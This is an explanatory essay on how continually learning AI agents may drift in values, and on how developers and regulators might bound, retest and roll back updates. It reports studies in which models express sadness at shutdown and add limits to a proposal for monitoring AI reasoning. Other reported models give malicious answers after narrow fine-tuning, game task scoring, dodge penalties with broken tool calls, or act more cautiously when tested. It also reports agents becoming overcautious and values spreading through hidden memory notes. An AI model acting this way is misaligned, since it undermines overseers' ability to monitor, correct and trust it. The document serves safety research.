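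Herd offered only anecdotes as evidence, such as chatbots with memory that claimed to be self-aware, and called them noisy. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports later, more relevant experiments on safety training that teaches models not to attribute consciousness to themselves. The training also made them less inclined to attribute minds to animals and natural objects, and reduced their spiritual beliefs. When the researchers strengthened an internal direction associated with consciousness, the tendency to attribute minds to other things returned. The models seem to apply the same concept of mind to themselves and to everything else, so what they learn about either affects how they see the other.

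GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. For *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious while still describing itself as an AI. They then asked it questions about 20 preferences that the examples didn't mention. The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said it wanted more independence. When a simulated colleague invited it to edit a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring.

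The model did this openly, and the researchers never saw it sabotage a task. It remained helpful even on tasks that conflicted with its stated preferences. The shifts were weaker in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Instructing GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect than the training did, so some of the change may be role-play. Still, training on 600 examples about one belief shifted the model's opinions on subjects the training didn't target.

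### Learning from work that someone pays for

Values can also change without reflection. Before release, a developer chooses the training tasks and can remove those that reward bad conduct, but after release a continual learner trains on whatever its customers want done. Subramani and colleagues describe this as another phase of training, with the new objective of doing well at the job.

Continual learning may change a model much as some jobs change people. Staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and negotiators often get better at manipulation. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. This training can reward deception even if nobody wants a deceptive agent.

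During live training, Cursor's Composer has already learned to avoid penalties by making broken tool calls and asking needless questions. Those were bad habits on particular tasks, but a greater worry is that a habit learned on one task could change how a model behaves in other situations, as it has in several experiments.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment or explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were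 misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models barely showed the effect.

Training on the same code did not produce similar behaviour when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The faulty code alone therefore doesn't explain the behaviour, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the model responds to the intention the examples imply. This matters for a coding agent that learns from live use, because customers may accept flawed code if it runs, and training would then reward it. The effect might be weaker in this case, because these customers don't intend any harm. Most of the experiments so far have used examples that another model wrote, so nobody knows how well the results carry over to real work.

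Researchers disagree about the cause (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). One account is that the model already represents a malicious character, one of many it learned from human writing, and that training makes this character more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with evidence of a small set of internal directions that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised its rate of such answers to as much as 45.4%. The narrow training seems to have pushed the model towards a concept it already had, as with the steering vectors found after other kinds of fine-tuning.

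*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its researchers also produced misalignment with narrow training, and at first a few good examples seemed to erase it almost immediately. This quick recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper concludes that the effect is brittle and may partly reflect quirks in the data. This brittleness is not very reassuring in a model that keeps learning, because nobody evens out the data it learns from.

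Even harmless training can make a model's character less steady. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested how consistently models answered the same question while playing the same character. Training on insecure code lowered this consistency by 75% on average, and training on secure code lowered it by 60%. Inconsistent answers usually differed by one point on the rating scale after training on secure code, but they more often differed by two or more after training on insecure code.

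*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) mentions a case from a commercial product, in which a quirk that OpenAI trained into one of a model's personas surfaced throughout the deployed model. OpenAI had chosen that training data. With a continual learner, a developer would have less control over the data and less time to notice a quirk spreading.

### How harmless notes make an agent less careful

An agent with frozen weights can change in a similar way. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents do ordinary, harmless web tasks and store lessons from them. They then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how often the agents complied. As a control, they replaced the stored lessons with extra instructions of the same length.

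| Model | No stored lessons | Stored lessons | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The control rules out that a longer prompt merely distracted the models. Zhao and colleagues read the cases where a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these lessons explained how to complete a task but not when to stop. For example, lighting a flame is normal in some household tasks and dangerous in others, but the stored lesson only describes how to do it. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents less safe, and none returned to its original level of safety as it kept learning.

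When the agents were also given harmful tasks and stored records of refusing them, they became safer but started to refuse harmless requests. This resembles the problem with the bowl in the fridge, where the record of a successful action left out the conditions that had made it work.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent accumulated memories, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In a customer-service setting, the change could happen suddenly after a particular incident.

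Rewriting notes can distort them as well. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference can grow stronger each time an agent summarises its memory. A note that a manager "would rather not bother customers with small price changes" could become "prefers not to notify customers" and then "never notify customers", even though each version looks like a fair summary of the one before.

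### Values that spread between copies

If copies of an agent share a memory, one copy's conclusions can spread to the others. Alex Mallen describes this danger in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, May 2025). In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. This usually has no effect, but occasionally the AI writes a prominent note in a memory bank that people can't read, so that later copies will care about the issue too. Over a long deployment, such notes could make a rare attitude common.

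Mallen argues that this process favours values that give a copy a reason to recruit its successors. A copy that wants long-term influence has such a reason, because successors who share its aims will help to achieve them, while a copy that likes short sentences does not. The values most likely to spread on purpose are therefore among the ones developers should worry about most.

To take invented numbers, suppose one session in 1,000 shows such an attitude, and each affected session leads to 1.2 affected sessions in the next round. After 20 rounds the share has grown by a factor of

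1.2²⁰ ≈ 38,

to nearly 4% of sessions. If each affected session led to only 0.9 more, the share would fall to about an eighth of its starting level. Small differences in how a memory is shared, or how often someone clears it, could decide whether an attitude spreads or dies out.

Mallen's post calls the risk speculative, and there were no clear examples when it was written. Something similar has since happened with beliefs. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) discusses reports of agents passing messages between separate test runs through a shared message board. An early agent posted a mistaken account of how the task was scored, and later agents accepted it. The reports also describe goals passing between runs.

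A model's values may also change in a less visible way when copies of it train on one another's output. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A company that trained its agents on their pooled work could therefore spread a trait that no reader would find in the text.

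### Why a trained character might hold

A continual learner's values need not get worse. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that developers will learn to give models a character that survives a lot of further training. One approach is to start building that character much earlier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, to about 10% of the documents a model read from the start of pretraining. The resulting models made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, while models that received the same reflections only at the end of pretraining did not.

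The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights to 19 points in one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. But the benefits shrank when the examples used in post-training didn't match the character from pretraining, so later training still matters. These models are very small by current standards, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish much about commercial models.

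Reflection could also improve a model's values. People have extended their moral concern to strangers and animals partly by noticing that their principles already covered them. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will reflect on its values and come to endorse them as its own. In the consent example, many people would prefer the agent that stopped charging for forgotten subscriptions. But the company might not, and it is hard to tell an unexpected improvement from a fault.

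Continual learning would let developers correct mistakes sooner. If an agent misjudges a new kind of situation, developers could train it on that situation the same day. *Position* (2026), which argues for continual reinforcement learning, adds that freezing a system doesn't make it safe, because the world changes and a fixed system gets worse at dealing with it. For example, an agent that never learned about a new kind of fraud would keep approving it.

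People can also inspect readable memories, which an ordinary model doesn't have. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that some agents learned to exploit the scoring of their tasks, and the evidence was in the text of their memories. Herd has become somewhat more optimistic since 2025 about keeping learning systems aligned, but is still not very optimistic.

### When a test result lapses

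A safety evaluation applies to one system, with particular weights, instructions, tools and memories. If the system learns, the result stops being valid once the system has changed enough that the same evaluation would give a different result, and no one can tell from elapsed time alone when that happens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this loss of validity to a half-life.

The Initiative imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from six months of use, during which no one attacks it or means to change its behaviour. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of these users turn out to be legitimate, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a test and behave more cautiously during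 tests than in ordinary use.

Findings that a model can't do something will probably go out of date soonest. Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of pretraining so that a model never learns it. Subramani and colleagues point out that a continual learner could pick up the missing knowledge after release, perhaps in pieces that each look harmless. Findings that a model can do something should stay true for longer, unless the model forgets how.

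Checking that the weights haven't changed is also not enough, because the agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiment became less safe while their weights stayed the same. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing a system with the memory settings it will use in practice, over histories that include pauses, disagreements and changes of topic.

Before release, a company can fill a memory bank with as much invented material as a real one would hold, but it can't easily imitate how real memories build up over months. Mallen notes that in a real deployment, each memory influences what the agent does next and therefore which memories it keeps. The failures that worry Mallen might only appear after months of this process.

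Repeated testing has its own trap. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each update reduced safe behaviour by 1%, then after 50 updates

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

of it would remain, a loss of about 40%. This is arithmetic and not a measurement, but it shows what to compare. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at release and testers use 1,000 requests. A 1% drop is about the size of the chance variation between two such tests, so every version would look like the one before it. After five updates the rate would be 90.3%, and a comparison with the original version would easily reveal the decline.

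### Bounded and readable updates

How long a test result stays valid depends on the kind of update. Subramani and colleagues call updates unbounded if they can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. They also ask whether people can read what the agent has learned. Unboundedness and readability are both matters of degree.

| | People can read the update | People can't read the update |
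|---|---|---|
| Bounded | An instruction file with a length limit | A small adapter with a limit on how far it can change the model |
| Unbounded | A scaffold that the agent can rewrite without limit | Repeated training of all the weights |

The bottom-right combination is the most worrying. An overseer could find the sentence "never notify customers" in an instruction file and delete it, but no one knows how to reliably find the same lesson in a model's weights, and further training can keep adding to it. Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the public, but could use them internally for difficult research. Companies might also feel pressure to release them if open-source versions worked much better than the bounded kind.

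Even files that people can read need monitoring. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) points out that agents now have separate files for skills, memories and personality, which people, other programs or the agent itself can edit. Any edit can change later behaviour, so a company has to keep a history of the files as well as the current text. Reading a note doesn't always reveal its effect, since a few lines about honey and dolphins can ruin a model's mathematics.

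There are several ways to bound an update to the weights. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes training that lowers a combined loss, which in simplified form is

L_new(θ) + λ · R(π_θ, π_earlier).

The first term measures how badly the model satisfies current preferences. The second measures how far its behaviour has moved from earlier versions that met the developer's standards, and λ is the weight on this second term. The second term discourages drift but sets no limit on it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which the loss of safety must stay below a tolerance δ throughout training. But measuring safety after every step takes a lot of computation, so the researchers look for the training examples that cause the most drift.

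The effects of an update also depend on which part of the model it changes. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) trained a model on seven tasks in sequence and measured how much its internal activity changed on general mathematics problems. When training could change only a memory table indexed by short sequences of words, the change in activity reached about 25% after the first task and stayed there. When training used a single LoRA adapter, the change kept growing and reached 97%. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that an unsafe persona spread less to new subjects when training changed only the later layers.

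A model can stay within a limit on distance and still behave differently, though. Wu found that forgetting tracked drift on inputs from the tasks the model had learned, and that drift on general inputs predicted it poorly. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to preserve refusals should measure drift on requests that the model ought to refuse. The malicious character behind emergent misalignment is represented by only a few internal directions, so a small change along them could do a lot of harm.

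### Learning inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most literal way to bound an update. Companies often release a model compressed to four bits per weight, so that each weight is stored as one of 16 codes, plus a scale shared with neighbouring weights. Safety reviews and certificates refer to that exact file, and ordinary training would replace it with a different one.

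A code stands for a range of values. In a simplified case, suppose the available values are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. A weight stored as 0.30 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35, because any number in that range rounds to 0.30. In-Cell Learning trains the weight only within this range. It calculates the weight in use as

w = ŵ + M · tanh(u),

where ŵ is the stored value, M is the distance it may move (just under 0.05 here) and u is what training adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of training can push the weight out of its range. If training moves the weight to 0.33, rounding brings it back to 0.30, and the original file is intact. The update is a separate file that an operator can subtract at any time.

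The ranges have room for a lot of knowledge. On published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method stored between 83% and 99% of a collection of real facts. Liu and colleagues also taught a model with 8 billion weights six tasks in sequence, reviewing old material along the way. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task, but its score on new tasks fell by about half over the sequence. The room inside the ranges eventually runs out, and the operator then has to round the weights again and issue a new file. In their tests, rounding again changed between 1% and 35% of the codes.

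Liu and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that such a model stays within what its evaluators approved. The model in use behaves differently from the certified file, so they do not claim that its safety tests still apply. The operator keeps a certified version to go back to, an exact record of the difference and a known limit on how far each weight can move. A model can stay within that limit and still be useless, and presumably it could also be unsafe. In one failed run, every weight was inside its permitted range, yet the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million. A released model scored between 11 and 29 on the texts they used for comparison.

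### Testing again, retraining and rolling back

Since no bound can replace testing, a developer has to decide when to test again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests automatically sending a model back for evaluation when it drifts too far from its tested state. It also proposes keeping logs of what the model learned. Interpretability might eventually make frequent checks easier by letting developers monitor the internal features that produce refusals instead of trying thousands of prompts, but the tools for following such features through training don't yet exist.

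*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), about AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, recommends introducing any update in stages. The developer first tests the update on a fixed set of scenarios, including ones that earlier versions handled safely. The developer then runs it alongside the current version or on a small share of the work, and watches the results before giving it full authority. The paper warns that an update's success at its new task is not evidence that the system is still safe.

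This would be practical for a system like Cursor's, which already tests each version of Composer before release. A company whose agents each learned separately would have to test thousands of models. It might instead test a sample of them, along with any that had drifted unusually far.

Developers could also repair drift as they go. Subramani and colleagues imagine a daily cycle similar to Cursor's, in which the model gets a small amount of character training before it returns to work. This applies replay to the model's conduct, but the right amount is hard to judge, because the agents that stored refusals became overcautious. The character training would also have to cover new situations. Repeating the two original examples of consent every night would not settle what the agent should do about a forgotten renewal.

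If repair fails, the developer can return to an earlier version. Mallen notes that a developer can almost always reset an AI to its initial state, and can limit in advance how far a problem spreads by giving groups of agents separate memories or clearing them periodically. After a reset, the customer loses whatever the agent had learned, so companies will be reluctant to use one on weak evidence. A reset may also be incomplete, because the restored version could read code, documents and messages the agent left behind and learn the same things again.

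### Rules for changes after release

The law already makes some allowance for products that learn. The EU's AI Act addresses them most directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose.

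Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Article 15 requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from later.

A general coding agent would not usually be high-risk under the Act, but the model inside it may be subject to separate duties for general-purpose AI. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable of these models, companies should update their risk reports when a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, including through further training. This requirement suits a model that is updated occasionally better than one that changes every few hours.

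The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Under a law passed in late 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside the plan generally still needs one.

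For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and commit to a minimum accuracy for every version. The software would still have one purpose, and doctors could check its answers against later diagnoses. The maker of the payments agent could also specify how the agent will learn, how far it may drift and which tests it must keep passing. But the maker would find it much harder to describe in advance how the agent will interpret consent after a year of renewals and price rises.
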